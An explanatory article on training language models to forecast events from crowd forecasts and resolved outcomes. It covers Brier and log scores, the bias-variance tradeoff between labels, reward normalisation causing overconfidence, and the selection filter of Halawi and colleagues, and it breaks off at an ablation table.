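# Training forecasting models on crowd forecasts and resolved outcomes to beat the crowd

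## What does it mean to train on crowd forecasts and still beat the crowd?

A crowd forecast is the probability that a group of forecasters, or a prediction market, assigns at a stated time to a future event. Forecasting platforms and prediction markets publish these probabilities for events such as elections, rocket launches and wars. Researchers now train large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to forecast the same sorts of events. Training needs a target answer, which can be either the resolved outcome or the crowd forecast. The resolved outcome is the settled answer to the question, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no. It is free of the crowd's misjudgements, but it may arrive years after the question. The crowd forecast is available early and is usually good, but it contains the crowd's mistakes. Training on crowd forecasts and still beating the crowd means learning from those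 probabilities without keeping the mistakes.

### The life of a question

Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, give a sample question from spring 2023 on whether Starship, SpaceX's large rocket, would lift off before 1 May. The question opened on 17 April. SpaceX had planned to launch that day but called it off because of a frozen valve. Forecasters could enter probabilities until the question closed on 30 April or the answer was known, whichever came first. It resolved Yes on 20 April. Someone who entered a probability on 18 April could use only what was known by then, so 18 April was the forecast date, meaning the date whose information a forecast may use.

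The crowd forecast moves during this window because people join, leave and change their minds. On Metaculus, a website that collects probabilities from thousands of forecasters, the crowd forecast is the median of their forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. In the site's five-day example, Alex gives 80% and Bailey 60% on the first day, so the crowd forecast is 70%. Cedar enters 20% on the second day, and the median drops to 60%. Bailey withdraws after the third day, which leaves 80% and 20%, so the crowd forecast ends at 50%. The values for earlier days stay on record, so one question can supply many snapshots of the crowd forecast.

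A prediction market's forecast comes from trading. A Yes share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. On Polymarket, a new market has no price until two traders' offers match. For example, if one trader offers $0.60 for Yes and another offers $0.40 for No, their combined dollar buys one share of each. The site then displays the midpoint between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell, so offers of $0.34 and $0.40 give 37%. If the gap is wider than $0.10, the site shows the last trade instead, so a snapshot of a quiet market may record an old opinion. Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz found in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (2006) that prices are usually close to the traders' average belief, though sometimes with a bias.

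Other sites calculate the crowd forecast differently, so "the crowd" means something slightly different on each platform. Good Judgment Open, for instance, averages the most recent 40% of each forecaster's entries.

### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over questions, so lower is better. If the five-day question above resolves Yes, the crowd's first-day forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and its last forecast of 50% scores 0.25. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so that score is a useful baseline for judging skill.

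The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and here higher is better. A forecast of 70% scores ln 0.7 = −0.36 if the event happens and ln 0.3 = −1.20 if it does not. The log score penalizes confident mistakes much more than the Brier score does. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 when right and loses a further 2.3 when wrong. Under the Brier score, the same move raises the penalty for being wrong by less than 0.02.

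Both scores are proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected result by stating the probability they actually believe. The algebra is short for the Brier score. Someone who believes p and states q can expect a score of

(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecast cannot change p(1 − p), which comes from the uncertainty of the event, and (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p. Some plausible-looking scoring rules do not reward honest forecasts in this way. Metaculus gives the example of a rule that scores a forecast by the probability it placed on the actual result. If the question is whether a fair die will show a six, stating 5% scores 0.80 on average, while the honest 17% scores 0.72. Under the log score the honest answer does better, averaging −0.45 against −0.54. Cosma Shalizi's teaching note *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) shows that the absolute difference between forecast and outcome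 has the same flaw, because anyone who thinks an event more likely than not does best by stating 100%. A model trained on such a score would learn to round its probabilities to 0% or 100%.

A good Brier score requires both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply; in Shalizi's example, it snows on 90% of the days for which the forecast gives a 90% chance of snow. If 30 of 100 questions resolve Yes, a forecaster who answers 30% every time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21. A second forecaster gives 10% to 60 of the questions, of which 6 resolve Yes, and 60% to the other 40, of which 24 resolve Yes. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but scores a better 0.15.

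*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) compared a small language model with Polymarket on 1,265 questions. With forecasts sorted into ten bins, the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency was 5.4 percentage points for one version of the model and a similar 4.3 for the market. But the model's Brier score was 0.192, worse than the market's 0.151. Most of that difference probably arose because the model was worse at separating likely events from unlikely ones. Recalibration, which adjusts probabilities using resolved questions, would do little to fix that.

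### How a language model learns to forecast

A language model writes text piece by piece, and its internal weights determine how probable each next piece is. Supervised fine-tuning takes a model that already writes well and trains it further on pairs of inputs and target answers. For forecasting, the input contains a question and usually some news, and the target is a probability, often preceded by an argument. Training adjusts the weights to make each target more probable given its input. Halawi and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4 on 6,000 such pairs. The procedure itself doesn't check targets against real outcomes, so a model given a target of 70% learns to write 70% whether or not that is a good forecast.

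Reinforcement learning doesn't need a target text. The model writes several answers to the same question, a program gives each one a reward, and the algorithm makes the better answers more probable and the worse ones less probable. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) describes a common variant, group relative policy optimisation, which compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. If 31 attempts at a hard problem fail and one succeeds, the algorithm strongly reinforces the successful one. Turtel and colleagues used the negative Brier score as the reward.

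The choice of label still determines what the model learns. Suppose the model answers the same question four times, with 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%, the crowd forecast is 50%, and the event happens. If the reward is the Brier score against the outcome, 60% and 70% score better than the group average and become more probable. If the reward is based on squared distance from the crowd forecast, 40%, 50% and 60% become more probable and 70% becomes less probable. Training on the outcome moves the model towards what happened, which may be luck on a single question, while training on the crowd forecast moves it towards what people thought.

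With either method, researchers have to account for what the model already knows. The knowledge cutoff is the date after which a model's training data hold no information. Researchers can backtest a model by asking about events that have resolved since the cutoff and supplying only information from before the forecast date. Halawi and colleagues, whose main model had an April 2023 cutoff, tested on questions that opened from June 2023 onwards. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can recall the outcomes of older events instead of searching or reasoning. Such recall is one form of leakage, which occurs when information from after the forecast date reaches the model, its labels or the comparison.

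### Questions without answers

People also ask AI systems about events that may not be settled for years. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* gives the example of whether the United States and China will go to war before 2035. If they don't, the question has no outcome until 2035. Some questions never get an outcome. Metaculus resolves a question as Ambiguous when the facts stay unclear and annuls it when one of its assumptions fails, and it scores neither. Lee and colleagues also mention questions that have no rigorous resolution criteria, such as whether ChatGPT has had a positive effect on English education.

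A developer who trains only on resolved outcomes has no label for any of these. But the war question already has a crowd forecast, which can serve as a proxy label, meaning a training target that stands in for the outcome. Levy used the 512 Polymarket questions with the highest trading volume and treated the current price as the truth, reasoning that markets give the best available estimate of it. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes outcomes as authoritative but sparse and delayed, and market prices as far more frequent but affected by thin trading, herding and participants' errors.

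A model that only copies the crowd also copies those errors. If the crowd gives 80% to a class of events that happen 70% of the time, then by the formula above, a perfect copy scores (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01 worse on average than it could, however many crowd forecasts it trains on. Individual forecasters' mistakes tend to cancel in a crowd, but according to Metaculus, only if the group doesn't lean the same way. Averaging doesn't remove systematic errors, which recur across similar questions. Lee and colleagues conclude that it is difficult to beat the market by training on market forecasts alone, and recommend training on outcomes too.

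### What counts as beating the crowd

A model beats the crowd when it has a better average score than the crowd forecast, using the same questions, forecast dates and scoring rule for both. For the Brier score, the average of (q − y)² − (c − y)² has to be negative by more than chance would explain, where q is the model's forecast, c is the crowd forecast and y is the outcome.

The date of the crowd forecast matters because the forecast changes over time. In the five-day example, a model that gives 60% on the last day scores 0.16, which beats that day's crowd forecast (0.25) but loses to the first day's (0.09). More often the crowd improves with time, so a model with Friday's news easily beats Monday's crowd forecast. Turtel and colleagues guard against this by using the Polymarket price from the exact moment the model's information ends.

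Forecasting questions vary widely in difficulty, so a model's score means little without the crowd's score on the same questions. In the test set used by Halawi and colleagues, where lower scores are better, the crowd scored 0.104 on Metaculus questions and 0.200 on questions from Manifold, a play-money market. Their system scored worse than the crowd overall, 0.179 to 0.149. It did better, 0.240 to 0.247, on the 22% of forecasts where the crowd was unsure, the question had opened recently and the system had found at least five relevant articles. They had chosen those conditions using separate questions, so the result is fair for that subset, but it does not carry over to the other 78%.

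Some scoring rules make it impossible for a model to beat the crowd, whatever the data show. Levy reports that a small trained model's forecasts were closer to market prices than those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model. The market's own price gets the best possible score on that measure, so no model could beat the crowd by it, even one that was right every time it disagreed with the market.

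Beating the crowd alone, in this strict sense, is different from improving its forecasts by combining them with a model's. Halawi and colleagues averaged their system's forecasts with the crowd's, giving the crowd four times the weight, which improved the score from the crowd's 0.149 to 0.146. The gain is about as large as the standard error of the crowd's score, so the evidence is modest, but a weaker forecaster can still add information that the crowd has missed. The trading simulation by Turtel and colleagues also suggests this. Their best model had a clearly worse Brier score than Polymarket, but hypothetical one-share bets on its side of every disagreement with the market earned $52 over the test set, after an assumed cost of one cent per trade.

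Matching the crowd without seeing its forecast is a separate achievement. A model that sees the crowd forecast can match it by copying. Metaculus hides the crowd forecast at the start of many tournament questions because human forecasters could also earn decent scores by copying. A model that matched the crowd using only news would be valuable even if it never beat a market, because most questions people ask have no crowd forecast. Beating other models doesn't show that a model can match the crowd. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on resolved Polymarket questions to gather its own evidence. The model finished ahead of four leading models on 265 questions, scoring 0.254 against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. That margin is probably within chance, and always answering 50% scores 0.25 on the ordinary Brier scale.

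## What does each label teach, and why use both?

The ideal label would be the probability that a well-informed forecaster should have stated on the forecast date, and both labels only approximate it. A resolved outcome is always 0 or 1, so it is far from that probability on most questions, although these errors average out over many similar questions. A crowd forecast is usually much closer, but it can be wrong in the same direction on every question of a certain type. The better label therefore depends on how many similar questions a developer has.

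### How many outcomes is a crowd forecast worth?

Suppose N similar questions each have a true probability p of resolving Yes. "True probability" here means the best forecast that anyone could make from the information available on the forecast date. A developer who doesn't know p could estimate it by averaging the N outcomes. Luck will put this average somewhat above or below p. If the questions resolve independently, its expected squared error is

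p(1 − p)/N.

The developer could instead average the N crowd forecasts. Let b be the crowd's systematic error, which is the same on all N questions, and let s be the standard deviation of its random error, which varies from question to question and averages zero. The expected squared error is then

b² + s²/N.

Statisticians call b the bias of an estimate and the part that shrinks with N its variance. Outcomes have a large variance but no bias, while crowd forecasts have a small variance but a bias that remains however many of them the developer collects. Xu and colleagues also describe the choice between outcome rewards and market-price rewards as a tradeoff between variance and bias.

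If p = 0.6 and b = s = 0.1, the crowd's forecasts scatter around 70% when the true probability is 60%. A single outcome has an expected squared error of 0.24 and a single crowd forecast has 0.02, so it takes an average of 12 outcomes to match one crowd forecast. When both are averaged over N questions, they are equally accurate if 0.24/N = 0.01 + 0.01/N, which gives N = 23. With more than 23 questions, the outcomes give the more accurate estimate, because averaging doesn't remove the crowd's bias, which keeps its expected squared error above 0.01.

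Combining the two estimates can be more accurate than using either one alone. If their errors are independent, the squared error of a simple average is a quarter of the sum of their squared errors. At N = 23, that is half the squared error of either estimate. The table shows other values of N. Its last column uses the best possible weights, which are inversely proportional to each estimate's squared error.

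| Similar questions (N) | Outcomes only | Crowd forecasts only | Equal blend | Best blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2400 | 0.0200 | 0.0650 | 0.0185 |
| 10 | 0.0240 | 0.0110 | 0.0088 | 0.0075 |
| 23 | 0.0104 | 0.0104 | 0.0052 | 0.0052 |
| 100 | 0.0024 | 0.0101 | 0.0031 | 0.0019 |
| 1,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0100 | 0.0026 | 0.0002 |

An equal blend is worse than the crowd alone with one question (N = 1) and worse than the outcomes alone with 100. The best blend gives the outcomes a share of 8% at N = 1 and 81% at N = 100. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) already varies the shares within a single label. It gives a market probability 30% of the label when companies announce a takeover, and less as the deal nears its end. Setting the shares well requires at least a rough estimate of b, which can only come from outcomes.

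Training on outcomes becomes as accurate as training on crowd forecasts at (p(1 − p) − s²)/b² questions. If the crowd's systematic error b is 0.05 instead of 0.1, that number rises from 23 to 92, and if b is 0.02, it rises to 575. The smaller the crowd's systematic error, the more outcomes it takes to improve on the crowd. This is one reason to expect larger improvements from training on thinly traded markets than on famous ones.

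The formula for outcomes also assumes that the outcomes of different questions are independent. Lee and colleagues warn that a model can learn only from a limited period after its knowledge cutoff, so it might see many economic indicators during a boom and then do badly in a downturn. Those outcomes would be correlated because the boom affects them all. If the outcomes of any two questions have a correlation of just 0.05, the error of their average can't fall below 0.05 × 0.24 = 0.012, however large N becomes. In the example above, the average outcome would then never be as accurate as the crowd.

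Research on distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher", has reached similar conclusions. *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026) summarises a 2020 result that labels close to the true probabilities reduce the variance of the quantity that training minimises, which helps the student generalise better. It also reports a 2025 analysis of linear regression, which found that no teacher can improve on direct training when there are more data points than parameters, but that a well-chosen teacher reduces the student's error when there are fewer.

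According to *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026), the best teacher is the one whose probabilities are closest to the true ones, which is not necessarily the one that is right most often. A crowd that gives 95% to events that happen 75% of the time picks the more likely outcome every time, but its probabilities have a systematic error of 0.2. Some of the theory leaves out systematic error. *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026), for instance, compares ordinary labels with noisy probability labels but assumes that the noise averages zero, so its comparison covers the crowd's random error s but not its systematic error b.

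### What can imitation average away?

A model that learns only from crowd forecasts can still beat the crowd slightly. In the example, a crowd forecast's Brier score is on average b² + s² = 0.02 worse than that of the true 60%. A model that minimises its squared distance from these forecasts does best by answering 70% every time, which averages out the random errors but keeps the systematic one. Its Brier score is then only b² = 0.01 worse than that of the true 60%.

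Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found this effect in chess in *Transcendence*. They trained a model only to imitate recorded games, and it sometimes played better than every player in its data. They attribute the improvement to low-temperature sampling, which makes a model choose its most probable move instead of varying its choices. Players blunder in different ways, so the most common move is often better than a typical player's move. According to *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), this works when the experts' errors are uncorrelated.

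If the training texts for similar questions end in 60%, 70% and 80%, supervised fine-tuning teaches a forecasting model to give each of these answers some of the time. A single answer still contains this scatter, so you have to average several answers to remove it.

Averaging does not remove errors that the whole crowd shares, and a model may learn those errors especially well. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which studied strong models trained on weaker models' labels, included an experiment with different kinds of artificial label error. Some errors were random noise that the strong model could not predict, while others followed from features it could see, so it could reproduce them perfectly. The experiment suggested that the structure of the errors matters a great deal, as well as their number. For example, if a crowd tends to overestimate the probability of dramatic events, a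 model can easily learn the same bias, because the wording of a question shows how dramatic the event is.

Imitating the crowd can also average away some of its knowledge. Suppose the crowd gives 80% to one question and 60% to another that looks the same to the model. A model that answers 70% to both removes noise if the difference is random, but loses information if the difference comes from a news report that the crowd read and the model didn't. The gain from imitation is therefore likely to be smaller than s² whenever the crowd is better informed than the model.

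### Could a later price be a better label?

Lee and colleagues add another candidate, the market price some time after the forecast date. Their example is a question asked in December 2023 about whether SpaceX would complete an orbital flight and return by June 2024. They simplify the story to one intermediate event, an initial test whose result arrives in February. Their model, a small Bayesian network, has just three unknowns: the probability π that the test succeeds, the probability β that the flight succeeds after a good test, and the probability α that it succeeds after a bad one. In December, the probability of a successful flight is

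p = (1 − π)α + πβ.

The paper gives no values, so as an example, let π be 2/3, β be 0.8 and α be 0.2, which makes p 0.6. An accurate December price would be 60%. An accurate February price would be 80% after a good test and 20% after a bad one, which averages 60% over many such questions. As a label for the December forecast, the February price has a variance of 0.08, compared with 0.24 for the outcome. The February price reflects luck in the test but not luck in the flight, which accounts for the other 0.16 of the outcome's variance.

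The February price also avoids some of the crowd's errors, but only those about events whose results are known by then. If traders wrongly believe that the test has an 80% chance of success, the December price will be 68%. By February they can see the test result, so the average February price is still 60%. But if they overestimate the flight's chance of success after a good test, at 90% instead of 80%, the error will raise both the December price and the average February price.

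Lee and colleagues then simulated the network. They added errors to the crowd's estimates of α, β and π. Some of the error was constant across trials, and the rest varied with who took part. For each number of trials, they averaged the early prices, the later prices and the outcomes, and measured how far each average was from p. Early prices were closest with few trials, and outcomes were closest with many. The more biased the market was, the fewer trials it took for outcomes to become the most accurate. Later prices could beat both when the number of trials was moderate and the crowd was especially unsure about π.

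The authors chose the error sizes to illustrate different patterns, so the simulation confirms that the trade-off follows from the assumptions but can't show where real markets fall on that trade-off. It is also unclear what N would be for a language model. If only American presidential elections count as similar to one another, N is tiny, because they happen every four years. The effective N is much larger for a model that can learn something about elections from mayoral races, or about deadlines from product launches. Lee and colleagues recommend market prices for rare kinds of question, outcomes for common kinds, and in some cases both. Later prices have the added advantage of being available for questions that are still open.

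### Levy's experiments with both labels

Levy tested how much the randomness of outcomes slows learning, using a task where the true probabilities are known. The task was a set of school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. In one version, the reward depended on the squared distance between the model's answer and the correct one. In another, a program treated the correct answer as a percentage chance and drew a random result, so a problem with the answer 60 got the label 100 with 60% probability and 0 otherwise. A control version rewarded only the format of the answer. Levy used a small model, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters.

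With true probabilities as labels, the model ended up giving exactly the right number about 75% of the time, compared with about 65% after 512 examples with random draws and about 67.5% with the format reward alone. Two early runs with random draws gave quite different results, so Levy repeated the experiment and found a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points between runs. The 10-point advantage of true probabilities over random draws is four times that, so it is very unlikely to be luck. Levy also concluded that random draws were usually worse than no labels, but that gap is only one standard deviation.

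The measure probably exaggerates how much the noise would worsen forecasts. It counts an answer of 58 as wrong when the correct answer is 60, although the same two-point error in a forecast adds only 0.0004 to the expected Brier score. The experiment also compares outcomes with perfect probabilities, which no real crowd supplies. It therefore measures the harm from variance with b and s set to zero.

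Levy's next experiment used the prices of 512 Polymarket questions as labels. The models read a short news summary, written by another AI system with internet access, and received a reward for matching the current price. They were scored with a version of the log score that uses the price in place of the outcome, and higher scores are better. Averaged over two runs each, the 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from −1.66 to −0.42, a 3-billion one from −0.98 to −0.31 and a 7-billion one from −1.00 to −0.41. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored −0.62 on the same questions without this training.

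These results show that a few hundred prices are enough to teach a small model to imitate a market better than a much larger untrained model does. The models were scored against the market price, so the results can't show that the small model beat the market. They also don't show that the small models became better forecasters in general. When Levy supplied longer summaries, Claude improved more than the trained models did.

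The trained models still depended on the summaries they read. One question was whether Israel or Iran would break their ceasefire by 11 July 2025. The summary wrongly reported that strikes had already resolved it as Yes, and the trained model answered 100% while the market price was 0.6%. Training on prices had taught the model how to turn a summary into a probability, but it couldn't give the model the traders' knowledge of the facts. In an October 2026 note, Levy also reports that four of the 512 short summaries contained the market price or a figure close to it, and calculates that this could change the gap between two models by at most 0.04. The trained models led Claude by 0.2 to 0.3, so they would still be ahead after a change of that size.

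Levy trained models of up to 14 billion parameters on the outcomes of resolved questions from Manifold and Metaculus, and let them look up versions of Wikipedia articles from before the forecast date. The training failed, and the models consistently settled on 50% for every question, which requires no research. Levy blamed noise in the outcomes. Xu and colleagues likewise warn that rewards based only on outcomes can, in some set-ups, lead a model to give the same base rate every time, because one final result gives little information about which searches or arguments were useful.

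But according to the October 2026 note, these experiments and the arithmetic ones used a reward calculation that has since turned out to be unsuitable for uncertain events. Levy says this weakens the outcome-based results.

### How can a reward calculation cause overconfidence?

Group relative policy optimisation is a training method that compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. The usual version then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This normalisation puts easy and hard problems on the same scale, but in forecasting it discards information about how bad a mistake was.

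A group of two answers shows why. Suppose the true probability is 60% and the model answers 60% once and 70% once. The 70% answer has the better Brier score by 0.07 if the event happens, and the worse score by 0.13 if it doesn't. On average its score is worse by 0.4 × 0.13 − 0.6 × 0.07 = 0.01, so training should favour 60%. But after normalisation the better answer gets +1 and the worse one gets −1, however large the gap between their scores. The 70% answer now earns 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 on average, so training favours it. The same calculation favours 80% over 70%, and so on up to certainty.

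Bereket and Leskovec (2025) demonstrated this in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* using 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each category with its own true probability. A simple model trained with normalisation learned to predict 99%, the highest probability available, for every category with a true probability above 50%, and 1%, the lowest, for every category below. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without normalisation. When they trained a language model to predict the results of gene-editing experiments, the calibration error was 0.292 with normalisation and 0.036 without it. The share of predictions on the right side of 50% was almost the same either way, so a developer who checked only that share would have missed the problem.

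Bereket and Leskovec trained their models with the log score. They showed that normalisation distorts the reward in a similar way under the Brier score, but did not train a model with that score. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained forecasting models with each score, with and without normalisation. Normalisation made the probabilities worse under both scores, again with little effect on how often the model gave the highest probability to the correct outcome. They also proved that on questions with several possible answers, normalisation can distort forecasts in other ways, such as flattening them or moving probability from one answer to another.

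This finding undermines Levy's arithmetic comparison but does less to explain the runs that settled on 50%. Normalisation does little harm when the label is the correct answer, because the best response in a group gets the highest reward whatever the scale, but it pushes an answer of 60 towards 100 when the label is a random draw. Part of the ten-point gap between the two versions may therefore come from the algorithm rather than the noise. On real yes-or-no questions, normalisation should push forecasts away from 50%, but Levy's models moved towards 50%, so something else must have contributed, perhaps the difficulty of learning to search Wikipedia at the same time.

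### Outcome-only training at larger scale

Other developers have since trained successfully on outcomes alone. Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model, the same size as Levy's largest, on 10,000 resolved Polymarket questions. They gave the model news headlines instead of asking it to find them. With normalisation and no other safeguards, 39% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and some were exactly 0 or 1. Without normalisation, 8% were that extreme. Their best method on these questions, which also avoids normalisation, improved the Brier score from 0.215 to 0.199.

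They then added 100,000 questions that a language model had generated from news articles, and combined seven forecasts for each test question. The score improved further to 0.190, though combining forecasts may account for some of the gain. This was significantly better than the 0.202 of o1, a much larger OpenAI model, but still well behind Polymarket's 0.151. Levy's thesis had cited an earlier version of this work as a sign that outcomes are too noisy, because the trained model hadn't beaten larger ones. The published results no longer support that argument.

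The model saw each question only once, because repeated passes led it to memorise what had happened. Lee and colleagues describe the same danger in training on outcomes. After enough repetition, they write, a model's forecasts on its training questions move towards 0% or 100%, and training gives it less incentive to search or reason. Ten passes over 1,000 outcomes still provide a sample of only 1,000.

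In a follow-up paper, *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) got a larger improvement by training a 32-billion-parameter model on only 5,120 generated questions. On 293 human-written Metaculus questions, the model's Brier score went from 0.247, barely better than always answering 50%, to 0.179. A model from the same family with seven times as many parameters, but without this training, scored 0.211. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the 32-billion-parameter model before training gave only 0.239, so most of the gain must have come from training and not from steadier answers. The paper gives no crowd score for these questions, so it is unclear how close the model came to the crowd.

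Training on outcomes can also improve a model that starts out much stronger. In *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 guest post for Thinking Machines, the forecasting company Mantic described training gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on about 10,000 questions. Mantic used the Brier score as the reward and did not divide by the standard deviation. The model's score on Metaculus questions from spring 2025 rose from 38.6 to 45.8, on a logarithmic scale where answering 50% every time earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. This means the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to what actually happened rose from about 65% to 69%. The trained model scored marginally higher than Gemini 3 Pro and the other leading models in the comparison.

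Training improved Mantic's model by seven points when the model received a research summary and tools for building a probability distribution, but by only three points without them. Mantic also found that training was more stable with the Brier score than with the log score. This is probably because the log score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily.

Asking the same question at several dates can get more from each outcome. Ye and colleagues trained a 106-billion-parameter model on 1,028 Polymarket events, most of them at several forecast dates, which gave 3,965 exercises. The model's Brier score, on a version for questions with several possible answers that runs from 0 to 2, improved from 0.731 to 0.626, compared with 0.668 when training used just one date per event. The extra dates show the model how the same event looks with more or less evidence, though they don't reduce the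 luck in each outcome. The benefit was greatest for forecasts made more than two weeks before the event was settled.

Their model did its own searching, so they could test whether training on outcomes had improved its searches or only its probability estimates. They gave the articles it found before and after training to the same set of language models, including the model itself. The articles found after training improved every model's score, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. When the trained and untrained models read identical articles, the trained one scored about 0.06 better. Training on outcomes therefore improved both skills, but mostly the ability to turn evidence into a probability. Afifi and colleagues trained a smaller searching model on about 2,100 questions, and its calibration improved by 30–40% while its searches fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per attempt.

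The crowd still forecast better than the trained model in Ye and colleagues' test. Before training, the model typically gave the actual result a little under half the probability that the crowd gave it. After training, it gave about two thirds of the crowd's probability. Outcome-only training thus works with a thousand to a hundred thousand questions, but the trained model did worse than Polymarket in both of these comparisons. None of these experiments shows which label is better, because none trained the same model on the same questions twice, once with prices and once with outcomes, and then scored both versions against what happened.

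### Why are outcomes more useful as corrections?

The strongest statistical reason to use both labels is that a developer can pool outcomes from questions with different true probabilities. So far, N has been the number of questions with the same true probability. If the developer uses outcomes to correct the crowd, N can include every question on which the crowd makes the same error.

Suppose there are 20 types of question, each with its own true probability, and the developer has 23 resolved questions of each type. The crowd overestimates all of them by ten percentage points. Using outcomes alone, the developer estimates each type's probability from its 23 results, with an expected squared error of about 0.01. The crowd forecasts alone have about the same error, and averaging the two estimates halves it, as before. But the developer can also average the difference between crowd forecast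 and outcome over all 460 questions, which gives a fairly precise estimate of the crowd's ten-point overestimate. Subtracting that estimate from the crowd forecasts reduces the expected squared error for each type to about 0.001.

This tenfold improvement requires the crowd to make the same error on every type of question. If it overestimates half of the types by ten points and underestimates the other half by ten, the average difference is zero and the correction changes nothing. The developer then has to find out which types have which error, and has fewer outcomes to learn from in each group. If there are 20 unrelated errors, the developer has to estimate each type's error from its own 23 questions.

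## What happens when a model is trained on its own forecasts that beat the crowd?

An early way to combine crowd forecasts and outcomes in training was to have a model make many forecasts and train on those that beat the crowd's. Halawi and colleagues used this method in 2024. The crowd forecast was both the score to beat and part of the training target, while the outcome was used only to select forecasts. Fine-tuning on the selected forecasts improved their system slightly. But a forecast can beat the crowd on one question by luck, so this kind of selection tends to produce overconfidence, and later developers have mostly used other methods.

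### How the filter works

For each question and forecast date, Halawi and colleagues retrieved two sets of news articles. They gave each set to GPT-4-1106-Preview and Claude 2.1, with four prompts per model, which produced 16 candidates, each a written argument ending in a probability. They kept a candidate only if its Brier score was better than the crowd's and its probability was within 0.15 of the crowd forecast. The training target was the candidate's argument, followed by the average of its probability and the crowd forecast.

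Suppose the crowd gives 60%. If the event happens, every candidate above 60% beats the crowd, but the 0.15 limit removes those above 75%. A remaining forecast of 70% is averaged with the crowd's 60% to give a target of 65%. If the event doesn't happen, the remaining candidates lie between 45% and 60%. Either way, no target is more than 7.5 percentage points from the crowd forecast. Lee and colleagues describe the rule as treating any answer between 60% and 75% as correct when the event happens. That range is right for the remaining candidates, but the description leaves out the averaging with the crowd.

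Halawi and colleagues kept 13,253 of the 73,632 candidates, or 18%, but fine-tuned on only the 6,000 most recent to save money. They fine-tuned an older version of GPT-4 because OpenAI did not yet offer fine-tuning for the newer one. The model therefore learned from forecasts by the newer version and a competing model, rather than strictly from its own.

### Why does the filter cause overconfidence?

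To beat the crowd on a yes-or-no question, a forecast only has to be closer to what happened. Suppose the true probability and the crowd forecast are both 70%, and the model answers 50% half of the time and 90% the other half. The candidates average 70%, so a model that learned from all of them would be right on average. But the filter keeps the 90% forecasts when the event happens and the 50% forecasts when it doesn't. The survivors therefore average

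0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78.

A candidate of exactly 70% would be the best possible forecast, but it could never survive, because it only ties with the crowd.

Halawi and colleagues added the 0.15 limit and the averaging because they foresaw this problem. The limit would exclude both candidates in the example. Candidates of 55% and 85% would just pass, and those that beat the crowd would average 76%. Averaging with the crowd forecast lowers the target to 73%. An error of three points adds only 0.0009 to the expected Brier score, compared with 0.0064 for an error of eight points. Halawi and colleagues also suggested repeating the process with the fine-tuned model, but the targets would still stay within 7.5 points of the crowd.

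More generally, let the true probability be p, and let half of the candidates lie a distance d above the crowd forecast c and half the same distance below it. The survivors average

c + (2p − 1)d.

The second term is positive whenever the event is more likely than not, so the filter pushes forecasts towards the likelier outcome, not necessarily towards the true probability. If the crowd gives 70% to events that happen 60% of the time and d is 0.15, the forecasts that pass the filter average 73%, which is further from the true rate than the crowd's 70%. If the events happen 80% of the time, those forecasts average 79%. The filter can therefore correct a crowd that is too cautious, but it makes an overconfident one worse.

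The filter can also teach a model which arguments improve forecasts. Suppose the crowd gives 70% to every question of a certain type, but recent news makes the true probability 80% on half of them and 60% on the rest. Half of the candidate forecasts are based on a correct reading of the news and give 80% or 60% accordingly, while the other half reverse the two. Before filtering, the candidates average 70% whatever the news. Those that pass the filter average 76% after good news and 72% after bad news. A model trained on them would learn that good news raises the probability, but its forecasts would differ by only 4 points between good and bad news instead of 20, and they would be 4 points too high on average.

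When all the candidate forecasts are on the same side of the crowd's, the filter can instead make a model too cautious. Suppose the crowd correctly gives 5% and the candidates are 10% and 18%. Both beat the crowd only if the event happens. Out of 100 such questions, only the five or so where it happened would enter the training data, all with targets above 5%. Halawi and colleagues found that their finished system rarely gave very low probabilities and did worse than the crowd on questions where the crowd was nearly certain. They suspected that safety training had made the models hedge, but the filter may also have contributed.

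*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) reports a similar problem with a filter that doesn't use a crowd. The task was to predict from training data whether a model would become misaligned, which happened in 26% of the training cases. The researchers sampled up to 20 forecasts per case and kept the one with the best Brier score, provided it was below 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. The forecasting model's probabilities tended to be too low, so its forecasts passed easily when misalignment didn't emerge and rarely when it did. Fine-tuning on the arguments that passed worked less well than fine-tuning on the outcomes alone.

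### What do the ablations credit to the filter?

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a system to see how much that part contributes. Halawi and colleagues tested several versions of theirs on the same questions:

| Forecasts used | Brier score |
|---|---|
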